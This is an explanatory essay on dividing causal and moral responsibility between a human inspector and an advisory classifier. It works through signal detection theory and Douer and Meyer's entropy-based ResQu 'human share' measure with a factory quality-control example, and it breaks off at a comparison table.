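# Dividing causal and moral responsibility between a human operator and an automated classifier

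## One decision made by a person and a classifier

An automated classifier sorts cases into two categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate payments or defective and intact machine parts. In many workplaces, a person, called the operator, sees each classification and accepts or overrules it. The action that follows is the joint output of the operator and the classifier. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all asked how much of such a decision is the person's, but they have not always meant the same thing by the question.

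Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, studied a simple case in the laboratory. Each participant played a factory's quality-control inspector and saw parts one at a time, as rectangles on a screen. Four in ten were defective. Defective parts were longer on average than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could sort them by eye without mistakes. A small square turned red if a classifier had labelled the part defective and green if it had labelled it intact. The inspector then clicked "Accept" or "Reject". Participants earned one point for a right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact part and lost two for accepting a defective part, since a factory loses more by shipping a bad part than by scrapping a good one.

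Suppose a real inspector doing this job sees a red light beside a part of middling length and rejects the part, which later proves to be sound. She made the final choice, but she would have accepted the same part under a green light, and other people built the classifier, decided how readily it should show red, and put it on her bench. It is hard to say whose error this was, partly because "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an outcome, and the inspector can have one of them without the others.

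### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. The captain's role made him responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. He held the winter storms responsible, and a storm can be responsible in this causal sense. Criminal and civil proceedings both found him responsible, meaning legally liable. His doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to control them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the people it discusses have this capacity, and lists moral responsibility as the fourth kind instead.

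The inspector's role responsibility consists of the duties of her job, which are to keep defective parts away from customers and to avoid scrapping too many good ones. These duties exist before any part arrives. In everyday speech, people also use "moral responsibility" to mean a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* excludes that usage and applies the term only to whether a person stands in the right relation to an action to answer for it. An employer can also assign a role badly. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should be clear, suit its context, be within the person's power and not conflict with the person's other duties. The role of an inspector who must catch every defect while passing sixty parts a minute fails the last two conditions.

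Causal responsibility concerns the effect of the inspector's contribution. For Porter and colleagues, an actor either was a cause of an outcome or was not, and need not have been the only cause or the main one. They suggest that a cause must be a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The inspector's click passes this test for every part she rejects, since no part reaches the scrap bin without it. A red light also passes whenever it tipped her towards rejecting. In those cases both are causes, but the test doesn't measure how much each contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, defined by the operator's actual contribution to what the whole system does. Dividing a decision between two parties requires this graded notion.

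The two authors also describe how an inspector can have a duty but little influence over the outcome. She may have a duty to keep bad parts from customers but no authority to stop the line. She may have that authority, but the system may be too opaque for her to control. Or she may be free to overrule every verdict, but the classifier is so good that her overruling barely changes what the factory ships.

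Moral responsibility requires more than causation. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally attributable to the inspector if she caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be blameworthy, she must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care that others could expect of her. Suppose a technician crosses two wires overnight, so that the red light now comes on for intact parts. The inspector causes the first wrong rejections the next morning, but they are not morally attributable to her because she had no way to know about the fault. The case of the sound part of middling length is harder. She chose freely and knew that some red lights are wrong, so it is reasonable to ask for her reasons. But if she looked carefully and weighed the light sensibly, she does not deserve blame.

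Liability is the legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. In a common-law negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. The inspector's employer may have to pay for her negligence even if it did nothing wrong, because the law can make employers vicariously liable for their employees. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition for liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, allows for vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. These positions are compatible if someone in the chain must have caused the harm but the party who pays need not have. Johnson goes further and describes strict liability as falling on people with no causal connection to the event. Her example is a company that pays for a defect in its product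 after doing everything possible to make it safe, but that company does have a causal connection to the event, since it made the product.

Only part of this scheme applies to the classifier, which can be a cause and can be given a task by engineers. According to Porter and colleagues, it cannot have duties, liability or moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. The classifier can therefore help cause a harm but cannot be to blame for it. If no human meets the conditions for blame either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

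### How the two parties connect

How much the inspector's choice can matter depends on how the procedure combines it with the classifier's verdict. In the laboratory factory, the verdict is advice. The inspector sees the light, and then her click alone decides what happens to the part. Alarms in industrial control rooms and many medical aids work the same way. Douer and Meyer divide the work of such a system into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), and a machine may perform all or part of any stage. An advisory classifier analyses the case and leaves the person to select the action.

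A factory could instead require both a red light and the inspector's vote to reject before scrapping a part, or it could treat either one as sufficient. Suppose each party alone flags 69 percent of defective parts and 31 percent of intact ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Requiring both votes wrongly scraps only about 10 percent of intact parts, but it catches only 48 percent of defective ones. Requiring just one vote catches 90 percent of defective parts but scraps 52 percent of intact ones. When both votes are required, a wrong rejection takes two mistakes, while a single mistake by either party lets a defective part through. When one vote is enough, a single mistake can scrap an intact part, and a defective part gets through only if both parties miss it.

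The classifier can also handle the clear cases automatically and pass only doubtful parts to the inspector, so she never sees most parts. Her job description may still make her answerable for the quality of everything the factory ships, although her choices affect only the parts she sees.

In debates about autonomous weapons, a human "in the loop" must authorize an attack before it goes ahead, while a human "on the loop" can abort an attack that otherwise proceeds. In the weapon that Douer and Meyer analyse, the operator may also engage something that the machine did not class as a target, so even the authorization requirement is not a rule that both must agree. Under both arrangements, the person makes the final decision and the machine's verdict is advice. Douer and Meyer conclude that the two arrangements can give the human the same causal responsibility if time is ignored. That is a big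 condition for a weapon, because an operator with two seconds to abort an attack may not manage it.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how each party judges from imperfect evidence. If the inspector, working alone, sorted many intact parts by length, they would form a bell curve, with most near the average and fewer towards either end. Defective parts would form a second curve of the same width, centred on a longer length. The curves overlap, so a part of middling length could be intact or defective.

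Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell. At d′ = 0 the bells coincide and length provides no evidence. Douer and Meyer gave half of their participants rectangles with a d′ of 1, a hard task, and the other half rectangles with a d′ of 2.3, a much easier one. The same measure applies to a classifier, whatever property of the part its sensors detect.

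Her decision depends on her cutoff as well as her sensitivity. She rejects any part longer than the cutoff and accepts the rest. The response criterion, β, is the strength of the evidence at the cutoff, measured by how many times more likely a defective part is to be that length than an intact part. At β = 1, the cutoff is where the two bell curves cross. A higher β means she requires stronger evidence before she rejects a part.

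Every judgement then has one of four results. Rejecting a defective part is a hit, or true positive, and accepting one is a miss, or false negative. Rejecting an intact part is a false alarm, or false positive. Accepting an intact part is called a "correct rejection", or true negative, because the inspector rejects the idea that the part is defective, not the part itself. Her rejection of the intact part was therefore a false alarm.

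Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the theory with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. A commuter who takes the car at the first cloud seldom gets wet but often drives in sunshine. The commuter needs a better forecast to make fewer errors of both kinds.

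Both classifiers in the factory experiment used β = 1. Their hit and false-alarm rates give the following results for 1,000 parts, 400 of them defective.

| | Less accurate classifier (d′ = 1.0) | More accurate classifier (d′ = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, red light (hits) | 276 | 348 |
| Defective, green light (misses) | 124 | 52 |
| Intact, red light (false alarms) | 186 | 78 |
| Intact, green light (correct rejections) | 414 | 522 |
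| Share of red lights that are right | 60% | 82% |
| Share of green lights that are right | 77% | 91% |

The last two rows show the predictive value of each verdict, the probability that the verdict is right when the classifier gives it. The inspector needs this figure because she sees the colour of the light and has to infer the state of the part. It depends as much on the base rate, the fraction of all parts that are defective, as on the classifier. If only 4 percent of parts were defective, the better classifier, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would show red for about 35 defective parts and 125 intact ones in every thousand. A red light would then be right only about 22 percent of the time.

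### Where to put the criterion

For an inspector who wants as many points as possible, the best criterion is

β* = (1 − P)/P × (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN)

where P is the base rate and each V is the payoff for one of the four results: a true negative, a false positive, a true positive and a false negative. The reasoning behind the formula is short. If a part is defective, rejecting it gains V_TP − V_FN over accepting it. If it is intact, rejecting it loses V_TN − V_FP. Rejection pays when the gain, multiplied by the probability that the part is defective, exceeds the loss multiplied by the probability that it is intact. Those probabilities depend on the base rate and on how common the part's length is in each of the two bells. Put the lengths on one side of the inequality and everything else on the other, and the formula appears.

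The first factor is the odds against a defect, so the rarer defects are, the stronger the evidence must be. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the example of a category half as common as its alternative: an observer who wants to be right as often as possible should choose it only on evidence at least twice as strong. The difference V_TN − V_FP is what the inspector has at stake with an intact part. The more a wrong rejection costs, the higher the criterion should be. V_TP − V_FN is what she has at stake with a defective part, and since it stands below the line, an expensive miss lowers the criterion. Payoffs can outweigh the base rate. If defective parts were twice as common as intact ones but the stakes on intact parts were three times as high, β* would be 1.5 and she should lean towards accepting. (Both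 differences must be positive, or no criterion of this kind maximizes her points.)

In the experiment, the odds against a defect are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The stakes are 2 points for an intact part and 3 for a defective one, a ratio of 2/3, so the odds multiplied by this ratio equal 1.

That value is best for earning points, and Maniscalco and colleagues warn against calling a criterion optimal without naming the goal. An inspector who only wanted the most right answers would ignore the payoffs and use 1.5. At lengths between the two cutoffs, a part is more likely to be intact than defective, but an inspector working alone for points should still reject it. Some wrong rejections therefore result from the factory's decision to deduct two points for a miss, not from a lapse of judgement.

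The light changes P in the calculation. After a red light from the better classifier, the inspector should replace the 40 percent base rate with 82 percent, and after a green light with 9 percent. Her best criterion, β, falls from 1 to about one seventh after red and rises to about 7 after green. The cutoff on the scale of lengths lies (ln β)/d′ standard deviations from the midpoint between the bell curves, where d′ is her own sensitivity, so the light should move her cutoff further if she is worse at telling the parts apart.

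An inspector with a d′ of 1 should reject about 93 percent of the intact parts that the better classifier has wrongly flagged. One with a d′ of 2.3 should reject about 38 percent and accept the rest. Both would be doing the job as well as they can, so we can infer little about how carefully the first inspector worked from her letting a false alarm stand.

These figures assume, as Douer and Meyer state explicitly, that the person and the machine draw on unrelated properties of the case. If the classifier also went by length, and misread it in the same way as the inspector, its light would add much less. Even with unrelated evidence, two parties with a d′ of 1 each can reach a combined sensitivity of at most √2, about 1.4. With a two-colour light the figure is nearer 1.3, because red and green don't show how strong the classifier's evidence was.

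### Entropy

Douer and Meyer use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to turn these probabilities into a share of the decision. The entropy of a variable X with possible values x is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero.

If a friend looks at a fair coin and reports correctly how it landed nine times in ten, someone who hears the report still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. This is the conditional entropy H(X|Y), the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. It is a full bit if the friend guesses at random and zero if the friend is always right. It is also zero if the friend always reports the opposite, since anyone who knows the habit can work out how the coin fell. Conditional entropy therefore measures how well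 the report predicts the coin, whether or not the report is true. In the ResQu model, the inspector's choice takes the place of the coin and the colour of the light takes the place of the report. Her score, the human share, is the fraction of the uncertainty about her choice that remains once one knows the colour.

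## The human share of a long run of decisions

If the factory logged the colour of the light and the inspector's decision for every part she checked in a year, someone who saw only the colours could guess most of the decisions. The human share reflects how much uncertainty remains in those guesses over the whole log. Douer and Meyer derive it from a general account of how a person and a machine handle a case together.

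### Four stages

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed the four classes of work that Douer and Meyer use as the stages of their model. The variables are Y for the machine and X for the person, and in the factory they stand for the following.

| Stage | Classifier | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Y₁ … Yₘ: its sensor readings | X₁ … Xₘ: the length she sees |
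| Analysing it | Yₐ: its probability that the part is defective | Xₐ: her probability that the part is defective |
| Selecting an action | Yₛ: red or green | Xₛ: reject or accept |
| Carrying it out | Z: the part is scrapped or shipped | Z: the same variable |

The notation allows for any number of possible states of the world and any number of measurable properties, from 1 to m. The inspector or the classifier may be unable to measure some of these properties. For instance, the inspector can see the length of a part but not what the classifier's sensors detect. The classifier's readings and programming determine its output, while the inspector's choice also depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

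Information can pass between the two parties. In the factory this happens once, when the inspector sees the light before deciding. The final action, Z, depends on what each party selected and on the rule for combining those selections. That rule can change from case to case. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking normally follows the driver's pedals, but it brakes without her if it detects a crash too close for her to prevent.

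### The definition

The general form of the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The denominator, H(Z), is how uncertain an observer would be about what will happen to a part if they knew only how often the factory scraps one. The numerator is how uncertain they would still be if they also knew everything the machine measured, calculated and selected. Douer and Meyer assume that no other noise enters the system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the human operator.

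For a yes/no classifier that only gives advice, they shorten the formula. The inspector's click settles what happens to the part, so Z is the same as her choice, X. The classifier influences her only through the colour of the light, Y. The share becomes

Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the colour and the choice taken as a pair. An analyst needs just four frequencies to work this out: how often the inspector rejects after red, accepts after red, rejects after green and accepts after green.

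A share of 0 means that anyone who knows the colour can predict the operator's choice with certainty. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case in a cheese factory, where an alert tells the operator that a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975 percent of the time, and climbing up to check the tank takes time and money, so the operator does best to start cleaning at every alert, even when he suspects that the tank is full. If he does so, his share is 0.

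A share of 1 means that the inspector rejects parts equally often after red and after green, so the colour gives no information about her choice. The share does not depend on whether her choices are good. She might judge length so well that she doesn't need the light, or she might be ignoring it and tossing a coin. If she rejected every part or accepted every part, both entropies would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

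Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which statisticians have long used, is the fraction of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when one learns another. With a yes/no classifier, the human share is one minus this coefficient. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), which develops a different measure for agents moving through a shared space, describes the idea behind the ResQu model as measuring how much of the outcome depends on the variability the human introduces.

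### Two cutoffs

An analyst with a log can count the four frequencies, but predicting them before the inspector judges any parts requires a theory of how she will use the light. Douer and Meyer assume that she combines the light with what she sees in the way that gives her the highest expected payoff.

In this example, an inspector with a d′ of 1 uses the better classifier, which has a d′ of 2.3. The base rate (0.4), the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a false alarm, −2 for a miss) and the criterion of 1 for each party working alone are the same as in the laboratory factory. The classifier shows red for 87.5 percent of defective parts and 12.5 percent of intact ones, rounded to one decimal place.

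Bayes' rule turns the colour into a new probability that the part is defective. If P is the base rate, h the classifier's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, then

P(defective | red) = P·h / [P·h + (1 − P)·f]

The top line is 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.35, the fraction of all parts that are defective and get a red light. Another 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 are intact and get a red light, so 0.425 of all parts get one. The red light's predictive value is therefore 0.35 / 0.425, or 82 percent. The same calculation for the green light gives 91 percent.

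Her best criterion falls from 1 to one seventh after a red light and rises to 7 after a green one because it is proportional to the odds against a defect. Before the light comes on, the odds that a part is defective are 2 to 3. A defective part is seven times as likely as an intact one to get a red light (0.875/0.125), so red multiplies these odds by seven, to 14 to 3. Green divides them by seven, to 2 to 21.

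The rule that a cutoff lies (ln β)/d′ from the midpoint turns each criterion into a length, and it follows from the shape of the bell curves. Measure length in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that the average intact part is at −d′/2 and the average defective part at +d′/2. At any point c, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the heights of the two curves is

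(c + d′/2)²/2 − (c − d′/2)²/2 = c·d′

The cutoff is the point where this equals ln β. Since ln 7 is about 1.95 and her d′ is 1, her cutoff should be −1.95 after a red light and +1.95 after a green one.

About 92 percent of all parts fall between these cutoffs, and for those she should do what the light indicates.

### Ten thousand parts

The table shows what happens to 10,000 parts if the inspector keeps to these cutoffs. Each entry is a product. For example, 3,500 defective parts get a red light, and she rejects the 99.3 percent of them that are longer than −1.95. (Because of rounding, some totals are off by one.)

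| Light and choice | Defective | Intact | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, reject | 3,474 | 695 | 4,169 |
| Red, accept | 25 | 56 | 81 |
| Green, reject | 37 | 38 | 75 |
| Green, accept | 463 | 5,212 | 5,675 |

The human share depends only on the last column, because whether the part was defective can't be determined from the light's colour or the inspector's choice. The inspector follows about 98 percent of red lights and 99 percent of green ones.

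The entropies follow from these counts:

- The light is red 42.5 percent of the time, so H(Y) = 0.984 bits.
- She rejects 42.4 percent of parts, so H(X) = 0.983 bits.
- The four combinations of colour and choice have a joint entropy H(X,Y) of 1.099 bits.
- After a red light she accepts 1.9 percent of parts, which leaves 0.136 bits of uncertainty about her choice. After a green light she rejects 1.3 percent, which leaves 0.101 bits. Weighted by how often each colour appears, the average is H(X|Y) = 0.116 bits.

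The human share is 0.116/0.983, or about 12 percent. Subtracting H(Y) from H(X,Y) gives the same numerator. (Douer and Meyer, in their paper on the experiment, print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). This is a slip, though it hardly matters here because H(X) and H(Y) are almost equal.)

The inspector's share is 12 percent, although she overrules the light for only 156 parts in 10,000, or 1.6 percent, because entropy rises steeply from zero. A yes/no event that happens 1.6 percent of the time already has an entropy of about 0.12 bits, so a few unpredictable exceptions raise her share well above 1.6 percent. The share does not measure the percentage of decisions she made herself.

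Her exceptions do help the factory a little. She is right in 93 of the 156 cases and wrong in 63. Following the light every time would earn about 7,000 points over the 10,000 parts, and her exceptions add about 70.

### What counts as the person's

The inspector and the classifier often agree because both respond to whether the part is defective. When a long part gets a red light and she rejects it, knowing either the length or the light would have helped an observer predict her choice. Douer and Meyer measure only her unique contribution, the part of her choice that the machine's variables do not predict, so her share excludes whatever could have come from either source.

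Swapping the roles gives the classifier's unique share. If an observer knows the length of every part, as the inspector sees it, but not the colour of the light, about 86 percent of the uncertainty about her choice remains, and this is the classifier's unique share. The human and classifier shares add up to 98 percent, and the missing 2 percent reflects the overlap between length and light. The overlap is small in this example, but in general it would be a mistake to subtract the human share from 100 percent and call the rest the machine's unique contribution.

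*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) counts the overlap toward the human's share instead. It defines the human contribution to a generated text as the information the text shares with the person's input, divided by all the information in the text. If we treat the length of the part as the inspector's input and her choice as the output, this ratio gives her about 14 percent instead of 12. Both figures are valid, but the 12 percent measures what she adds to the machine, while the 14 percent measures how much we can learn about the result from her own evidence.

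The short formula differs slightly from the general definition because it uses only the classifier's verdict, while the general definition also uses its sensor readings. A reading that barely triggered the red light makes a defect less likely than a reading far past the threshold, so the part is slightly more likely to be short and the inspector is slightly more likely to accept it. An observer who knew the readings could therefore predict the inspector's decisions a little better than one who knew only the colour of the light. Even if the observer also knew the true state of every part, the inspector's share would still be at least about 10.4 percent, so the short formula overstates it by at most 1.4 percentage points here.

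### What the calculation assumes

The definition requires no assumption about how sensible the inspector is, and it applies to any log with enough entries. The prediction of 12 percent requires much stronger assumptions, most of which Douer and Meyer state.

One condition, mentioned earlier as unrelated evidence, is that the inspector's and the classifier's observations are independent once we know the true state of the part. Long parts will still get red lights more often than short ones, since defective parts tend to be long and tend to get red lights. But among intact parts, the longer ones must be no more likely to get a red light than the shorter ones, and the same must hold among defective parts. This is plausible if the inspector judges by eye and the classifier uses, say, an electrical test. It fails if a bad camera angle distorts both observations so that some intact parts seem long.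 The classifier would then wrongly flag parts that also look defective to the inspector, and her second look would tend to confirm its mistakes.

An inspector who knew how strongly her errors and the AI's were related could adjust her cutoffs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a decision maker who does not know this. When the errors are negatively correlated, a joint decision rule can still guarantee an improvement over the person's own judgement. Positive correlation leaves the AI's signal useful, but the person can safely use less of it. The model's inspector avoids this problem because she knows that the errors are unrelated.

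She must also know the classifier's sensitivity and cutoff, which determine its error rates. She then knows how many red lights are wrong, but not which ones. Real operators often have to learn the error rates from experience, and some never find out whether a particular classification was right.

The result also depends heavily on the model's assumption that she uses this knowledge perfectly. If she moved her cutoffs only half as far, to about −0.97 and +0.97, her share would be 48 percent instead of 12, because she would be relying too heavily on her own weaker evidence. A high share in a log can therefore be a sign of poor judgement as well as of real influence. People in the laboratory did tend to move their cutoffs too little.

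Ordinary performance statistics can easily miss such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of AI advice usually focus on how accurate people are and how often they agree with the machine. Those measures do not show whether the design of the advice has changed how much evidence people require. Checking the model's assumption in a real factory would involve estimating the inspector's two cutoffs separately.

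The classifier's designers and the inspector must also assign the same payoffs to the four possible results, and her payoffs must not depend on the colour of the light. The second condition is easy to break, because a manager may be much angrier about a defective part that the classifier flagged and the inspector let through than about one that both of them missed. Suppose she loses five points instead of two for letting through a flagged defect. With the same eyesight and the same classifier, her best cutoff after a red light drops from −1.95 to about −2.64, and she should overrule fewer than one red light in 250, compared with about one in 50 before.

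Douer and Meyer also use bell curves of equal width, mainly for convenience. An analyst could still calculate the four frequencies from curves of another shape and use the same formula. The model also leaves out time, so its result is the same whether the inspector has one second or thirty seconds for each part.

Finally, the whole system must be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not drift, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record of one system reveals those probabilities. The first condition fails if an inspector is still learning the job or gets tired by the afternoon, or if a supplier starts sending worse metal. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, recommend restricting the calculation to periods when conditions were steady. In their experiment, they used only the parts that participants judged after learning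 effects had worn off. If no period is steady enough, they advise treating the score with caution and checking how much it changes under different assumptions.

A short log can give a misleading share even when conditions are perfectly steady. The ideal inspector in the worked example overrules the light about once in 64 parts. In a batch of 50, there is a 46 percent chance that she never overrules it, and an analyst who looked only at that batch would calculate a share of zero. If she followed the same policy but happened to overrule the light once, the share would be roughly 12 percent, and if she did so twice, it would be roughly 20 percent.

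## How accuracy and payoffs change the human share

The 12 percent share is for an inspector with a d′ of 1 paired with a classifier with a d′ of 2.3. Douer and Meyer also calculated the best possible inspector's share for the other pairings in their laboratory factory. The base rate and payoffs stay the same, and the inspector and classifier each use a criterion of 1 when working alone.

| | Classifier d′ = 1 | Classifier d′ = 2.3 |
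|---|---|---|
| Inspector d′ = 1 | 69% | 12% |
| Inspector d′ = 2.3 | 87% | 47% |

The inspector's share falls as the classifier improves and rises as the inspector's eyesight improves. Douer and Meyer state this as a general proposition about operators who use the classifier's verdict as well as they can.

### Accuracy

A more sensitive classifier shows red for more of the defective parts and fewer of the intact ones, so either colour leaves the inspector with less doubt. Her best cutoff moves further down after a red light and further up after a green one. For an inspector with a d′ of 1, the cutoffs are 0.81 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint with the weaker classifier and 1.95 with the better one. She overrules about 18 percent of the weaker classifier's verdicts but only 1.6 percent of the better one's. As the classifier approaches perfection, the colour predicts her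 choice almost completely and her share approaches zero.

If the inspector improves instead, the colours mean the same as before and her two criteria don't change. But her cutoffs, which lie (ln β)/d′ from the midpoint, move closer to it. With the better classifier, raising her d′ from 1 to 2.3 moves them from 1.95 to 0.85, and she then overrules about 10 percent of verdicts. Douer and Meyer conclude that her choice depends less on the colour, so her share must rise.

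The published proof leaves out a second effect. A sharper inspector is right more often, so she agrees more often with any classifier that is also usually right, and more agreement lowers her share. The proposition still holds in the factory, where new calculations with the better classifier give shares of 12, 47, 52 and 54 percent for an inspector with a d′ of 1, 2.3, 3 and 4. But the gains shrink quickly, and the share is still far below 100 percent at a d′ of 4.

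Douer and Meyer summarize the two sensitivities as a ratio, R, the classifier's d′ divided by the operator's. They ran the model for every pair of sensitivities between 0.6 and 3, in a setting where one case in five is a target and both parties use a criterion of 2.7. The operator's share drops below 20 percent once R exceeds 2 and is very close to zero once R exceeds 3. When R is below one third, nearly the whole decision counts as the operator's. They report that other base rates and payoffs lead to the same conclusions, provided both parties use the same ones. A factory that knows its classifier is well over twice as sensitive as its inspectors can therefore expect the inspectors to have a small share, without measuring anyone's d′ exactly.

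The ratio is less informative when the operator and the classifier are about equally good. The operator's share is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor. Douer and Meyer explain that an accurate operator still gains from an accurate classifier and weighs both sources, whereas a poor classifier adds so little that even a poor operator relies on her own judgement.

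Their second proposition concerns the extremes. If both parties have the same payoffs, the share tends to 0 as R grows without limit and to 1 as R shrinks to zero. The proof uses the combined sensitivity of the pair, d′_eff. A rational operator with a classifier does at least as well as either party alone, and two unrelated sources of evidence can't do better than the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. Hence

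d′_A ≤ d′_eff ≤ √(d′_H² + d′_A²) = d′_A √(1 + 1/R²)

where A is the classifier and H the human. At R = 3 the upper bound is only 5 percent above the classifier's own sensitivity. The operator can hardly improve on the verdict, so she follows it, and her share vanishes. For small R the same reasoning runs the other way: the classifier can hardly improve on the operator, so she stops using it. Douer and Meyer then infer that her choice is independent of the verdict and her share is 1.

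### Payoffs that do not match

So far the inspector and the people who set up the classifier have wanted the same things. Suppose instead that the classifier's maker is very worried about complaints about defective parts and lowers its criterion from 1 to 0.03. With four parts in ten defective, that setting suits someone with 50 times as much at stake on a defective part as on an intact one, whereas the inspector has 1.5 times as much at stake. It would also suit someone who shared her payoffs but believed that 96 percent of parts were defective. The classifier still distinguishes defective parts from intact ones as well as before, with a d′ of 2.3, but it now shows red for 99.6 percent of defective parts and 65 percent of intact ones.

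Douer and Meyer predict that an inspector with a d′ of 1 will have a 73 percent share with this classifier, compared with 12 percent with the matched one. We can work out why from their parameters. Before any light comes on, the uncertainty about whether a part is defective is 0.97 bits, the entropy of a 40 percent chance. The next table shows how much of this uncertainty each classifier removes.

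| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that get a red light | 42.5% | 78.6% |
| Chance of a defect after red | 82% | 51% |
| Uncertainty left after red | 0.67 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Chance of a defect after green | 9% | 0.7% |
| Uncertainty left after green | 0.43 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.53 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Information the light gives | 0.44 bits | 0.17 bits |

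The last row is 0.97 minus the average remaining uncertainty. A green light from the mismatched classifier is very strong evidence, but only about one part in five gets one. The rest get a red light, which leaves the inspector with roughly even odds.

The usual rule gives her best response. A defective part is 1.54 times as likely as an intact one to get a red light (0.996/0.646), so her criterion after red is 1/1.54, or 0.65, and her cutoff is −0.43. She accepts about 35 percent of the parts with a red light, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty about her choice. After a green light, her cutoff is +4.55. Practically no part is that long, so she accepts everything and no uncertainty remains. The light is red for 78.6 percent of parts, so the average uncertainty is 0.786 × 0.93 = 0.73 bits. She rejects 51 percent of all parts, which gives her choices an entropy of almost one bit, so her share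 is 73 percent.

Douer and Meyer call this result non-intuitive and explain that a rational person relies less on a classifier whose preferences differ from hers, even if it detects better than she does. That describes her response to red, but she now always follows green. The distance between her two cutoffs, which they use elsewhere as a measure of trust, grows from 3.9 to 5.0. The classifier now puts nearly all the difficult parts under the same colour, so she has to sort them herself.

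She sorts them badly because her eyesight is no better than before. She earns about 707 points per 1,000 parts with the matched classifier, 419 with the mismatched one, and 260 without any classifier. A factory could thus multiply its inspectors' share by six just by setting the classifier badly, but it would ship more bad parts and scrap more good ones. People who want humans to have more influence over automated decisions should therefore consider where the added influence comes from.

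The effect of a mismatch between the operator's and the classifier's criteria depends on their sensitivities. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, an operator three times as sensitive as the classifier has a very high share whatever its criterion, because she makes little use of the classifier anyway. When the classifier is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 10 percent if the criteria are similar but reaches 40 to 50 percent if they differ by more than a factor of ten. A mismatch has an even stronger effect when the classifier is only one and a half times as sensitive and neither party is very good, because the classifier's verdict is then not accurate enough to make up for a criterion that doesn't suit her.

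### Does the share measure causation?

Douer and Meyer present the share as a measure of causal responsibility. To test that description, suppose the inspector never looks at the light. She would scrap exactly the same parts if it showed colours at random. The classifier has no effect on her decisions, so a measure of causation should attribute all of them to her. The results below are new, but the calculations use Douer and Meyer's formula for this inspector, with a base rate of 0.4 and the better classifier at a criterion of 1.

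Suppose the inspector also has a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 1. She and the classifier each catch 87.5 percent of defective parts and wrongly flag 12.5 percent of intact ones, and their errors are independent. The two therefore agree in flagging 76.6 percent of the defective parts (0.875 × 0.875) and 1.6 percent of the intact ones (0.125 × 0.125). In a batch of 1,000, they both flag 306 defective parts and 9 intact ones, or about 316 in total if the counts are added before rounding. Her choices are then as follows.

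| | Reject | Accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 316 | 109 | 425 |
| Green light | 109 | 466 | 575 |

She accepts 25.7 percent of the parts with a red light, which leaves 0.82 bits of uncertainty about her choice, and rejects 19.0 percent of those with a green light, which leaves 0.70 bits. The weighted average is 0.753 bits. The entropy of her choices is 0.984 bits, so the formula puts her share at 0.753/0.984, or 77 percent rather than 100, even though she never saw the light.

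If she had perfect eyesight, she would reject every defective part and nothing else, which means 350 of the 425 parts with a red light and 50 of the 575 with a green one. Her choice would always match the state of the part, so once the colour is known, the uncertainty about her choice would equal the uncertainty about the part, which is 0.53 bits, as in the earlier table. The entropy of her choices would be 0.97 bits, making her share 55 percent. This is lower than before, even though she would be better at judging parts without help.

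This happens because the state of the part affects both the colour and her choice. Similarly, two thermometers in the same room will agree, so someone who reads one can predict the other, although neither affects the other. This kind of predictability lowers the human share just as the classifier's influence would.

If an inspector decides on each part by tossing a coin, her share is 100 percent because the coin is independent of the light. The inspectors' points show how differently they perform.

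| Inspector, with the better classifier | Human share | Points per 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2.3, makes the best use of the light | 47% | 838 |
| d′ of 2.3, ignores the light | 77% | 700 |
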